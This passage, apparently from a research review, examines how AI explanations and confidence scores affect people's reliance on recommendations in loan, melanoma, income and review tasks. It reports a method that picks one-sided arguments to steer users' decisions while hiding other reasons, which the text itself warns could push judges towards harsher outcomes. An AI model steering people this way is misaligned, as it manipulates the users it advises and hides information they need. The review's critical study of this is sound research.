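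The measure d' (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong recommendations, in standard deviations:

d' = z(share of right recommendations followed) − z(share of wrong recommendations followed)

The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Officers without explanations follow 75% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so their d' is 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. With the persuasive explanation, the shares are 90% and 80%, and d' falls to 1.28 − 0.84 = 0.44. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that people with a d' of 0 cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

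A second measure, c, describes the threshold:

c = −½ × [z(share of right followed) + z(share of wrong followed)]

c measures whether the officer is inclined to follow recommendations (negative) or reject them (positive). It is −0.34 without explanations, −1.06 with the persuasive explanation and −0.05 with the calibrating one. If an explanation only lowered the threshold, d' would stay at 0.67, and officers who followed 72 right recommendations would also follow about 15 wrong ones. With the persuasive explanation they follow 16 wrong ones, which is slightly worse.

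*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) notes that both formulas assume the two sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. The formulas also need many wrong recommendations to give a stable result. If the officers with the persuasive explanation had followed 14 wrong recommendations instead of 16, their d' would be 0.76, and the explanation would seem to have improved their judgement.

### What people would have answered anyway

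Suppose an officer never looks at the recommendations and gets 70% of the cases right on her own. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she will agree with 56 of its 80 right answers and 6 of its 20 wrong ones. Her d' is 1.05, higher than that of the officers without explanations, although she hasn't assessed any recommendations. *Explain To Decide* (2023) makes the general point that rates of following advice cannot distinguish good judgement of the advice from answers that happen to match it. If an explanation was so tedious that officers stopped looking at the model, d' could therefore rise from 0.67 to 1.05 while accuracy stayed at 70%.

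Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for an answer before they show the recommendation. They can then calculate the switch rate, which is how often people change to the model's answer when it differs from their own. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out two more specific measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the model is right. It is the share of these in which the person ends up with the right answer.
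- Relative self-reliance covers cases where the person's first answer is right and the model is wrong. It is the share of these in which the person keeps the right answer.

A calibrating explanation helps people correct their own mistakes more often, or keep their right answers more often, without making them worse at the other. A persuasive one leads them to correct more mistakes but keep fewer right answers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found something close to the persuasive pattern. People whose explanations included examples corrected their own mistakes more often than people who saw only important features, but they kept their right answers less often than people without explanations. The estimates were imprecise, with the second effect somewhere between 1% and 25%. However, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI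 Decision-Making* (2023) found that feature-based explanations reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, while example-based ones did not.

Berger and colleagues calculated such rates for ten datasets on people who made decisions with AI advice, in tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. These averages correspond to a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and too reluctant to take it. The AI was right in most of the disagreements, and always switching to its answer would have raised accuracy by roughly three points. Pure persuasion would have improved these decisions on average, but it would have removed the human check on the AI's mistakes.

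Berger and colleagues also looked at 16 versions of these tasks with explanations or similar help, and found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination or greater willingness to follow the AI's recommendations. All 16 came from only three research projects, so this finding doesn't rule out that some explanations help.

### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI if they answer first. They gave 298 people data on 15 university students and asked whether each student would graduate or drop out. The researchers fixed the AI's predictions in advance so that 11 of the 15 were right. About half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the rest saw it immediately. Some participants in each group also saw an explanation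 that listed and highlighted the three facts that best fitted the prediction.

The participants who answered first had about 1.6 times the odds of following a wrong prediction. Explanations made no significant difference. Spillner and colleagues had reason to expect that asking for a first answer would reduce overreliance, as Buçinca and colleagues had found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. The AI was simulated and the participants had nothing at stake, so the result may not hold for professionals. But it shows that the method of measuring reliance can change how much people rely on the AI, and that researchers should test an explanation in the same sequence of steps in which people will use it.

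When asking people for a first answer would interfere with the experiment, researchers can use a control group that never sees the AI. Suppose 40% of the control group disagree with the model on a case where it is right, compared with 30% of the people who see its recommendation. Seeing the recommendation then led about a quarter of those who would have disagreed to agree. Berger and colleagues used this method for experiments without first answers. It works only for groups, because researchers can't tell which individuals changed their minds.

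Participants in the experiment with students followed 73% of the AI's predictions, and their final accuracy was also 73%, the same as the AI's. These figures imply that the average participant followed about nine of the 11 right predictions and two of the four wrong ones. Participants therefore matched the AI's accuracy without copying it, because they corrected about two of its mistakes and made about two new ones.

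Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the AI in a questionnaire. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 with how often they followed the AI, so they accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. The agreement rate and the switch rate, which both measure behaviour, had a correlation of 0.70. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similarly weak correlation, 0.26, between people's ratings of their own reliance and how often they used the AI's explanations.

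Trust was higher with explanations than without among people who answered first (3.34 compared with 3.20 on a five-point scale), but lower among those who didn't (3.09 compared with 3.25). The same explanation could therefore pass or fail a criterion based on perceived trustworthiness, such as Dorsch and Moll's, depending on when people saw it.

### Control groups

People may also not read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 283 people who gave a first answer in the same student task, about half of them from the experiment above. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the answer that contradicted the data, and 87% of those who saw the explanation did not follow it. In that case the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, which gave people little reason to read on. But if explanations influence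 people who have hardly read them, the cause may be the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

Experiments therefore need several control groups. One group should see the recommendation without an explanation. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) points out that without such a group, researchers may not know whether explanations have any influence. Another group should see the recommendation and the confidence score, but no reason. Suppose officers make better decisions with "Approve. A will almost certainly repay, because A has a steady job" than with "Approve". The improvement could come entirely from "almost certainly". To measure what the reason adds, researchers have to compare the full explanation with "Approve. A will almost certainly repay".

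A third control is a placebic explanation, which looks like a reason but contains no useful information. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, described in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019). A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. For small requests, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason and 94% when the reason was being in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information, 93% agreed.

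Eiband and colleagues tested a nutrition app on three groups of ten people. One group saw a placebic explanation, which asked for personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Another saw a real explanation, which described how the app used those details to calculate calories, and the third saw none. Both groups with explanations reported more trust than the group without. When participants chose lunch for a woman who disliked salad, the app recommended a salad. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, but nobody in the group without one did.

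Groups of ten are too small to establish an effect, and there was no right answer about whether to choose the salad. The real explanations also stated how certain the system was, and the four people in that group who chose the salad said the stated certainty had persuaded them. Without a group that saw only the certainty, the effect of the reasons can't be separated from the effect of the certainty.

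A placebic explanation can also affect how users judge a system, sometimes unfavourably. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If a placebo makes the model seem less accurate, a real explanation will seem helpful by comparison even if it is no better than giving no explanation. Experiments with a placebo therefore still need a group that receives no explanations.

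The placebo should also be hard to recognise. Researchers can highlight words at random, as Lai and Tan did in one version of their hotel-review test, or borrow the explanation from another case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used borrowed explanations in a test with forecasts of a household's electricity use. Real and borrowed explanations both increased confidence, and neither improved accuracy. The judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment would need repeating with people.

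The content of an explanation sometimes matters. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that people who practised chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebic ones. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the same line of research found that users were equally satisfied with both, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

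Explanations that depend on the model's confidence also need to be compared with explanations that use the same wording in every case. Suppose one group of officers reads "probably" for every applicant, while another reads "almost certainly" for A and "slightly more likely than not" for B. If the first group distinguishes good recommendations from bad at least as well as the second, then fitting the words to the model's confidence did not help the second group do so.

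## Do explanations that change with confidence improve decisions?

Doctors have already used explanations that, like the one for applicant C, vary with how sure the system is of each feature. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) tested a system that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, or ordinary moles.

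### Strong evidence and some evidence

To build the system, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 photographs of melanomas and nevi. They already knew each diagnosis, and explained it by choosing features from a fixed list and outlining where they saw them. The list includes grey patterns and black dots at the edge of the lesion for melanoma, and a single pattern in a single colour for nevi. A neural network then learned to detect these features. The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, so the features in its explanations are the ones that led to the diagnosis. The doctor sees the names of the detected features and an outline around the part of the photograph that most influenced the detection.

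Chanda and colleagues used temperature scaling to calibrate the score the network gives each feature. If the score is above 0.7, the explanation reads "strong evidence of" the feature. Otherwise, it reads "some evidence of" the feature. They took the cutoff from earlier research on uncalibrated scores, so it may not be the best one for calibrated scores.

These labels grade feature confidence, meaning how sure the network is that a feature is present, not how strongly the feature points to melanoma or how probable melanoma is. Suppose the network is nearly certain of grey patterns and barely detects a second melanoma feature. The diagnosis then depends on the second feature, but the doctor reads "strong evidence" of the first. She may not be told about the second at all, because a doubtful feature gets its own explanation only when there is no strong one.

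In the experiment, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, diagnosed the same 15 photographs (one of them a repeat) in three rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw the system's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis and the explanation in the third. At least two weeks passed between rounds, and nobody told them that the photographs were the same. They also rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the system's, from 1 to 10:

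| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi diagnosed correctly. The system's diagnosis improved it significantly, but the explanation did not improve it further. Overall agreement, confidence and trust increased significantly. Agreement with wrong diagnoses also increased, but not significantly, and the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of 11.

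Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. The averages in the table, which combine their figures for certain and uncertain cases, rose by less than 4%. The larger percentages are probably averages of the changes in individual ratings, where a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%. Trust depended much more on whether the doctor agreed with the system than on the explanations, averaging 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't.

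The agreement rates roughly indicate whether doctors became better at recognising wrong diagnoses. The system was right about 81% of the time, which implies that doctors followed about 80% of its right diagnoses without explanations and 82% with them. Their d', a measure of how well they distinguished right diagnoses from wrong ones, therefore fell from about 0.52 to 0.46. The explanations seem to have made doctors slightly more willing to follow the system rather than better at judging when to follow it, although each doctor saw only about three wrong diagnoses and the change could be due to chance.

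The graded wording seems to have made little difference. In cases with strong evidence of at least one feature, doctors' average confidence rose from 7.54 to 7.82 when they saw the explanation. In the other cases, where they read only "some evidence", it rose almost as much, from 7.47 to 7.69. Trust rose from 6.74 to 6.95 in the cases with strong evidence and from 6.67 to 6.96 in the others, so the weaker wording didn't make doctors trust the system less.

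Doctors in the study by Chanda and colleagues were more confident in the cases with strong evidence, by 0.13 points on a ten-point scale when they saw explanations and by 0.07 points when they saw only the diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues note that only the first gap was significant, but the labels can explain at most the difference between the two gaps, 0.06 points.

The content of the reasons may have mattered more than how they were graded. When both the doctor and the system diagnosed melanoma, doctors gave higher trust ratings if the system named the same features they had chosen in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). For nevi, the correlation was slightly negative. The system often explained a nevus as a "melanoma simulator" because one annotator had chosen this description for most nevi, and many doctors disagreed with it.

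Dermatologists can't reliably judge whether the system is right by checking whether its reasons match their own, because they often choose different features from each other. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical reasons), the overlap between two doctors explaining the same photograph averaged 0.28, about the same as between a doctor and the system.

The explanations may also suit some doctors better than others. Those with more experience of dermoscopy, which means examining skin under magnification, tended to gain slightly more from them. Doctors who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate with the system's diagnosis alone, and lost the most accuracy when Chanda and colleagues added explanations.

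Everyone saw the explanations in the last round, so some of the changes could come from seeing the photographs for a third time. The explanations also combined feature names, outlines and graded wording, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of each.

### Showing only the surest reason

A follow-up with a similar system did find an improvement in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 photographs, first with only the system's diagnosis and at least two weeks later with an explanation as well. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

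The researchers suggest three reasons why explanations helped here and not in 2024. The new classifier was more accurate (86.5% instead of 81%). The dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without also rating their confidence and trust. They also saw only the explanation in which the classifier was most confident, which is more likely to be correct and quicker to read. According to the follow-up, the 2024 experiment showed every feature the system detected, including doubtful ones. But the 2024 paper says that a doubtful feature was shown only when no feature was strong, so this difference may be smaller than the follow-up suggests.

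If leaving out doubtful reasons does help, that counts against the loan procedure, which always keeps them. However, a doctor can look at the lesion again whatever is in the explanation. The loan officer can't see from C's application that the record of the debt is unreliable, so she needs that information in the explanation.

The improvement in accuracy doesn't show that the dermatologists' reliance was better calibrated. Even with explanations, they were less accurate on average than the classifier, so they could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. In the 753 cases in the eye-movement analysis, agreement rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. These figures don't separate agreement with right diagnoses from agreement with wrong ones, so they don't settle the question either.

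The dermatologists looked more closely when they disagreed with the system's diagnosis in both rounds. Without explanations, their eyes came to rest on about 14 points per case when they agreed and 20 when they disagreed. With explanations, the numbers were 17 and 23. Chanda and colleagues point out that eye tracking cannot show why someone looks at something, so the extra looking could be a careful check of the reasons or just confusion.

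### One side when sure, two sides when unsure

An older approach varies how many answers the explanation gives reasons for. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, call this an adaptive explanation. It gives reasons only for the recommended answer when the AI's confidence is high, and adds reasons for the runner-up when confidence is low. The idea came from a pilot experiment in which explaining both answers seemed to help people when the AI was wrong but not when it was right.

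The main experiment had three tasks. Online workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 practice questions for the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions. Workers earned a bonus for judging more than 90% of the reviews correctly, which they could not do by copying the AI.

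For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences. In one example, the AI wrongly recommended "positive" for a book review, with 62.7% confidence. The explanation highlighted the most positive sentence in one colour and, because confidence was low, the most negative sentence in another. The cutoff for low confidence was the median, about 89%, so half the reviews got one-sided explanations and half got two-sided ones. Most of the AI's mistakes fell below the cutoff, where seven of the 25 recommendations were wrong, compared with one of the 25 above it.

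About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw only the recommendation and the confidence score, and the others also saw an explanation that was always one-sided, always two-sided or adaptive. The review task had two adaptive versions, one with highlights chosen by LIME and one with highlights chosen by a researcher. Researchers wrote all the explanations for the law questions.

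In all three tasks, people who saw adaptive explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. For beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone and 89% with the recommendation and score, which was also higher than the AI's own accuracy. None of the explanations significantly improved on that 89%, and highlights chosen by a researcher were no better than LIME's.

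The adaptive explanations seemed to change how often people agreed with the AI. In all three tasks, when the AI's confidence was below the cutoff, people who saw reasons for both sides agreed with it less often than people who saw reasons for only one. Bansal and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The drop in agreement is what a calibrating explanation should produce, but decisions didn't improve.

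This can happen because 18 of the 25 less confident recommendations were right. If the two-sided explanation made someone reject four more of them at random, about three of the four would be right, so the person would make more mistakes. People benefit only if they know which of these recommendations to reject. The second set of reasons was meant to help with this, but it appeared for all 25, whether the AI was right or wrong. Above the cutoff, people had to find a single mistake among 25 recommendations, each with reasons on one side only.

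The confidence score may also have left the adaptive explanations little to add, since everyone who got an explanation also saw the score. Some people made their own rules for using it. One wrote that if the AI was more than 85% confident, "I took his word for it." Such a person already treats clear-cut and uncertain cases differently, even when the explanations don't change.

People still liked the adaptive explanations. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% of those shown highlights chosen by a researcher found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those shown only the recommendation and the score. The gap was 16 percentage points for books and 18 for law questions.

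### Arguments chosen to change the user's mind

Adaptive explanations respond to the AI's confidence but not to what the user is likely to decide. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that accounts for both. It estimates whether a person should rely on a recommendation, then chooses the arguments most likely to lead them to that choice.

Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The recommendations came from random forests that were right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 wrote an argument about each feature, such as that ten years of education makes a high income less likely. It saw only the case and the recommendation, and Li and colleagues say its arguments may not reflect how the random forest reached that recommendation.

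In a first experiment, 134 people predicted incomes and 150 predicted reoffending. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw all the arguments at once, and some saw them one at a time in random order. Accuracy and reliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

For the second experiment, Li and colleagues added an algorithm that chooses the arguments for each case:

1. One model predicts how the person would decide without help. The algorithm combines this prediction with the AI's recommendation to get a target decision, which should be more accurate than either.
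2. Another model predicts how each argument would change the person's decision. Li and colleagues trained it on the people who had read the arguments one at a time and said whether they agreed with each. It predicted 74% of final decisions about income and 71% of those about reoffending.
3. The algorithm shows the argument that does most to make the target decision likely, taking into account the arguments that could follow. It stops when no further argument would help.

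The immediate value of an argument is

log [P(target decision after the argument) / P(target decision before it)]

Suppose the target decision for applicant B is to decline, and the officer has a 40% chance of declining. If reading about B's debt would raise this chance to 60%, the debt argument scores log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. If reading about B's steady job would lower it to 25%, the job argument scores log(0.25 / 0.40) = −0.47. The algorithm would mention the debt and probably leave out the job.

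In the second experiment, 447 participants predicted income and 397 predicted reoffending, with 15 cases each. People who saw arguments chosen by the algorithm were significantly more accurate than people who saw them ordered randomly or by importance according to LIME. When predicting income, they were also significantly more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation, but this difference was not significant for reoffending.

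The effect on reliance was clearer. In both tasks, people who saw the chosen arguments followed wrong recommendations significantly less often than people in every other group that saw recommendations. They did not reject right ones significantly more often, so by these measures the algorithm calibrated their reliance.

The algorithm also showed fewer arguments, about three per case instead of five in the income task, so people might have done better just because they had less to read. Li and colleagues checked this in another experiment with 50 people per group and task, in which every group saw about the same number of arguments. The algorithm's choice of arguments was still better, so it mattered which ones people saw.

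The algorithm achieved this by showing mainly one side. For income, 64% of the arguments it chose supported the AI's recommendation when the target decision matched that recommendation, and 11% did when the two differed. For reoffending, the shares were 69% and 15%. The mix was less one-sided when Li and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the AI was right. For reoffending, 50% of the arguments supported the recommendation when it was right and 37% did when it was wrong, because the target decision was sometimes wrong too.

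People's reliance therefore improved because the algorithm estimated well when they should rely on the AI and steered them accordingly. The results don't show that they became better at weighing reasons. With a different target, the same method could steer them towards worse decisions with equally plausible arguments. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to make judges harsher towards particular groups.

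The arguments would also be of little use for finding a biased model. When the algorithm was steering people toward accepting a prediction of high income, one of its most frequent arguments was that the person whose income was being predicted was male. GPT-4 wrote this argument without any information about whether the random forest gave weight to sex, so the argument is not evidence that the random forest discriminates.

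The arguments help people decide, which the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls utility, but Li and colleagues did not try to make them faithful to the model. For a loan model with known contributions, a designer could apply their algorithm to genuine reasons. It would still hide B's job from the officer whenever the target decision was to decline.

### Certainty in a language model's reasoning

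Many language models now show some of their reasoning along with an answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the reasoning*, tested how the apparent certainty of such reasoning affects people checking facts. In an online experiment with 68 participants, they varied whether the reasoning was correct, whether it was framed as certain, uncertain or neither, and whether it appeared immediately, after a delay or on request.

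Framing that expressed certainty increased people's trust, their confidence in their decisions and how often they took the AI's advice. Framing that expressed uncertainty reduced all three. People also trusted the reasoning more, and took the advice more often, when the reasoning was correct. The timing made no significant difference.

People respond to this kind of wording, unlike the doctors in the 2024 melanoma experiment, whose trust was about the same whether or not the evidence was strong. This may be because a doctor has her own view of the lesion, while someone checking an unfamiliar fact has little to go on except the AI's answer and how certain it sounds. The melanoma wording, such as "some evidence of grey patterns", also expressed doubt about one feature, whereas Sun and colleagues varied the certainty of the reasoning behind the answer.

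Sun and colleagues varied certainty and correctness independently, so their results don't show whether wording based on a calibrated confidence score would calibrate people's reliance or only persuade them. The researchers conclude that badly designed reasoning can support decisions and still miscalibrate trust.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller's evaluative AI goes further than adaptive explanations, because it presents both sides in every case, whatever the model's confidence, and makes no recommendation.

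Kornowicz asked participants to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each person. The AI was a logistic regression model trained on German survey data, and SHAP sorted the facts into evidence for and against. Of the five groups, one worked alone, one saw the model's probability as a recommendation, one saw the evidence, one saw both, and one could click separate buttons to see the evidence for and against.

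Participants earned more for better estimates, according to the Brier score. This is the average of

(estimated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. An estimate of 70% scores 0.09 if the person did and 0.49 if not, and lower is better. Anyone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 and earn no bonus, while a perfect score earned £6 on top of the basic £3. The Brier score punishes unjustified certainty, which makes it a good test for explanations meant to show how close a case is.

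Kornowicz found no significant improvement with evaluative AI, but Le and colleagues had found one. Kornowicz's version neither calibrated people's trust nor persuaded them. The experiments differed in ways that could matter. Le and colleagues gave people six features and asked them to classify house prices as low, medium or high, while Kornowicz's participants had 20 features to consider. Le and colleagues also showed some of the evidence from the start, so people couldn't miss it, whereas Kornowicz showed none until people clicked.

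People in a pretest also had trouble understanding evidence shown in bar charts like the ones Le and colleagues used, so Kornowicz added a written description. Each participant had only four cases. Kornowicz chose this number so that each case would carry a larger bonus, because Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make rarely. But with so few cases, a participant's score depends heavily on luck, so the experiment needs large groups to detect a modest improvement.

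### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different comparison groups. Bansal and colleagues compared adaptive explanations with recommendations that already included a confidence score. In the melanoma experiments and the work by Li and colleagues, the comparison group saw recommendations without a confidence score for each case. An explanation can easily improve on recommendations like these, because any hint about which ones are doubtful is new information.

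It also matters how accurate the AI is compared with the people using it. In the 2024 melanoma experiment, the system was about 15 points more accurate than the doctors working alone, so just persuading them to follow it more often could have improved their diagnoses. Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by choosing cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

The explanations also used different information. Bansal and colleagues used only the AI's confidence, while the melanoma labels used the network's confidence in each feature. Li and colleagues combined the recommendation with a prediction of the person's own judgement, which could show when the AI was likely to be wrong and the person likely to be right. This may be why only their method clearly reduced overreliance. Li and colleagues also varied the arguments for doubtful recommendations, whereas Bansal and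 colleagues added the same kind of counterargument to every doubtful one.

The four experiments with explanations that changed from case to case had these control groups:

| | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and confidence score | Reasons presented by the same rule in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | No | No |
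| Bansal and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |

Only Bansal and colleagues had both groups needed to separate the effect of adapting the reasons from the effects of the score and the reasons themselves. They adapted the number of sides the reasons covered, not the wording. The melanoma experiments graded the wording but had no group that saw the same features without the grades. Sun and colleagues included reasoning without certainty framing but did not test wording that followed a model's calibrated confidence.

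Li and colleagues could have included a group that simply saw the target decision, or a warning that the AI was probably wrong. If such a warning reduced overreliance as much as the chosen arguments did, it would be the more honest method, because it would not hide any reasons.

Two parts of the loan procedure are missing from all of these experiments. One is withholding the recommendation only in close cases like B's. Kornowicz withheld it from some groups in every case, and Bansal and colleagues never withheld it from people who had the AI's help. The other is telling people which fact is in doubt and what the result would be if that fact turned out differently, as C's explanation does. The melanoma labels come closest to this, but a doctor who read "some evidence" did not learn whether the diagnosis would change without that feature, and she could not order another test. To test C's explanation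 properly, researchers would have to let loan officers request a bank statement and count how often they did so when it could change the decision and when it could not.

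## What do confidence scores and reasons each contribute?

C's explanation contains both a score and reasons. Some experiments have studied the two separately, by giving some people only a score and others only reasons, or by comparing several kinds of reasons at high and low confidence.

### Scores alone and charts alone

In an early study from 2020, Zhang and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. Because the workers were not experts, the researchers also showed them how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned that much, and gave them 20 practice cases with the answers. Each worker then judged 40 people, making their own prediction first and then choosing between it and the model's. To include enough uncertain cases, the researchers drew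 eight people from each of five bands of the model's confidence, from 50–60% up to 90–100%.

In the main experiment, half of the 72 workers saw the model's confidence score. Those who didn't see it switched to the model's answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who did see it switched much more often when the score was above 80%, and perhaps slightly less often when it was below 60%. The score had the same effect on workers who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer. They must have been reacting to the number itself, since they couldn't check whether the answer looked sensible.

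A second experiment compared nine new workers, who saw a bar chart of the contributions calculated with SHAP, with nine who had seen the score and nine who had seen neither. Like the workers who had seen neither, those with charts switched about equally often whether the model was confident or not. Nine people are far too few to show that charts have no effect, but the difference between charts and scores was statistically significant.

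Zhang and colleagues suggest a reason for this. In two low-confidence examples they give, the longest bar was for marital status, which is a sensible reason to predict a high income whether confidence is high or low. To notice the low confidence, a worker would have had to add up the bars on each side and see that they nearly cancelled. The loan officer would face the same problem, because the steady job contributes +1.2 for both A and B, and if she reads only the first bar, she sees the same reason to approve both.

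### Why the answers were no more accurate

Confidence scores affected when workers followed the model, but workers who saw them gave no more accurate final answers than those who didn't. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band. A low score correctly indicated that the model might be wrong, but the workers' own answers were even more likely to be wrong. At high confidence, the workers seldom disagreed with the model, so following it more often made little difference.

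Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 clear-cut cases and 60 of 100 uncertain ones, while an officer working alone is right in 85 and 50. If she follows the model in every clear-cut case and her own judgement in every uncertain one, she gets 90 + 50 = 140 of the 200 cases right, or 70%. She would get 67.5% right working alone and 75% by always following the model. To beat the model with this strategy, she has to be right in more than 60 of the uncertain cases. If she often had information like B's new nursing degree, she might get 70 of them right, which would bring her total to 80%.

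Zhang and colleagues tried to give half of their workers an advantage of this kind. These workers used a model that they knew didn't take marital status into account. But this model was 83% accurate on test data, compared with 84% for the full model, so knowing marital status added little, and these workers did not trust the model any less. In the later experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where people and the AI were about equally accurate, people who saw the AI's confidence score beat the AI on beer reviews.

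### Examples, highlights and rules

A bar chart is only one way of giving reasons. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, compared three styles, which they based on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory of reasoning:

- An inductive explanation shows similar cases and leaves the person to work out the general rule. For B, it might show three past applicants with similar jobs and debts whom the model would also approve.
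- An abductive explanation highlights the parts of the case that influenced the output and leaves the person to work out why they matter. For B, it might shade the job green and the debt red. A bar chart of contributions belongs here too.
- A deductive explanation states the rule as well, for example that the model approves applicants who have a steady job and no missed payments. This is the closest of the three to a Toulmin-style argument, which includes a warrant.

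In one experiment, 659 people each identified a single handwritten digit, and in another, 665 people each judged whether a single review was good, average or bad. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and most also saw an explanation in one of the three styles. Nobody saw the AI's confidence, which the researchers had measured by running the network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and checking how much its answers varied.

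People who saw an explanation said whether they thought the AI was very confident. When it was uncertain, only 22% recognised this. When it was certain, 16% of those judging digits and 14% of those judging reviews wrongly thought it was unsure. The explanations therefore gave people little idea of which answers were doubtful, which a score shows directly. People were not much better at judging their own answers. Of those given a review that pilot participants had found hard, only 14% said they were not very confident.

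The inductive style, which shows people similar examples, caused the most overreliance. When the AI was certain of a digit but wrong, these people's odds of answering correctly were about one eighth those of people who saw no explanation. Cau and colleagues point out that the examples all belong to the class the AI has chosen. If the AI mistakes a badly written 4 for a 9, it shows three 9s that resemble the 4, and the person may start to see a 9 as well.

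In both tasks, highlights made people agree with the AI more often when it was uncertain and less often when it was certain, roughly the opposite of the intended effect. Cau and colleagues have no explanation for this. Rules made people less accurate on digits when the AI was certain. For reviews, all three styles increased agreement when the AI was uncertain, and none had a significant effect on accuracy. In these uncertain cases, reasons without a score made people more likely to agree with the AI, whereas a low score might have made them hesitate.

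The comparison between styles has a weakness, however, because the researchers used a different set of eight digits for each style, and the AI was certain but wrong about only two in each set. If the two in the inductive group happened to look more like the AI's wrong answers than those in the other groups did, their effect would be wrongly attributed to the examples. The same problem affects the reviews.

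Cau and colleagues recommend showing people the AI's uncertainty. They also suggest choosing the explanation style according to how accurate the AI is at each confidence level, for instance using examples when designers want people to follow the AI's advice. That could raise average accuracy, but it would do so by persuasion, and they accept that people would do worse whenever the AI was wrong.

### Reasons next to a score

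The same researchers showed participants the AI's confidence score in a study of stock trading, *Supporting High-Uncertainty Decisions through AI and Logic-Style Explanations* (2023). The 184 participants, who had little or no trading experience, each decided whether to buy or sell four stocks. For each stock, they saw a price chart, several market indicators, the AI's forecast for the following week and its confidence, which was either low (12% to 55%) or high (75% to 90%). One stock came with no explanation, and the other three each came with a different style of explanation.

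When the model's confidence was high, people made the right decision 52.5% of the time with highlights, 50.5% with rules and 43.0% with examples. The published regression implies a rate below 40% without an explanation. Cau and colleagues think examples helped less because each one added another row of indicators to analyse, while highlights and rules pointed people to the indicators that mattered. When the model's confidence was low, people did best with no explanation, at 52.4%. The researchers conclude that a system should leave out explanations when its confidence is low.

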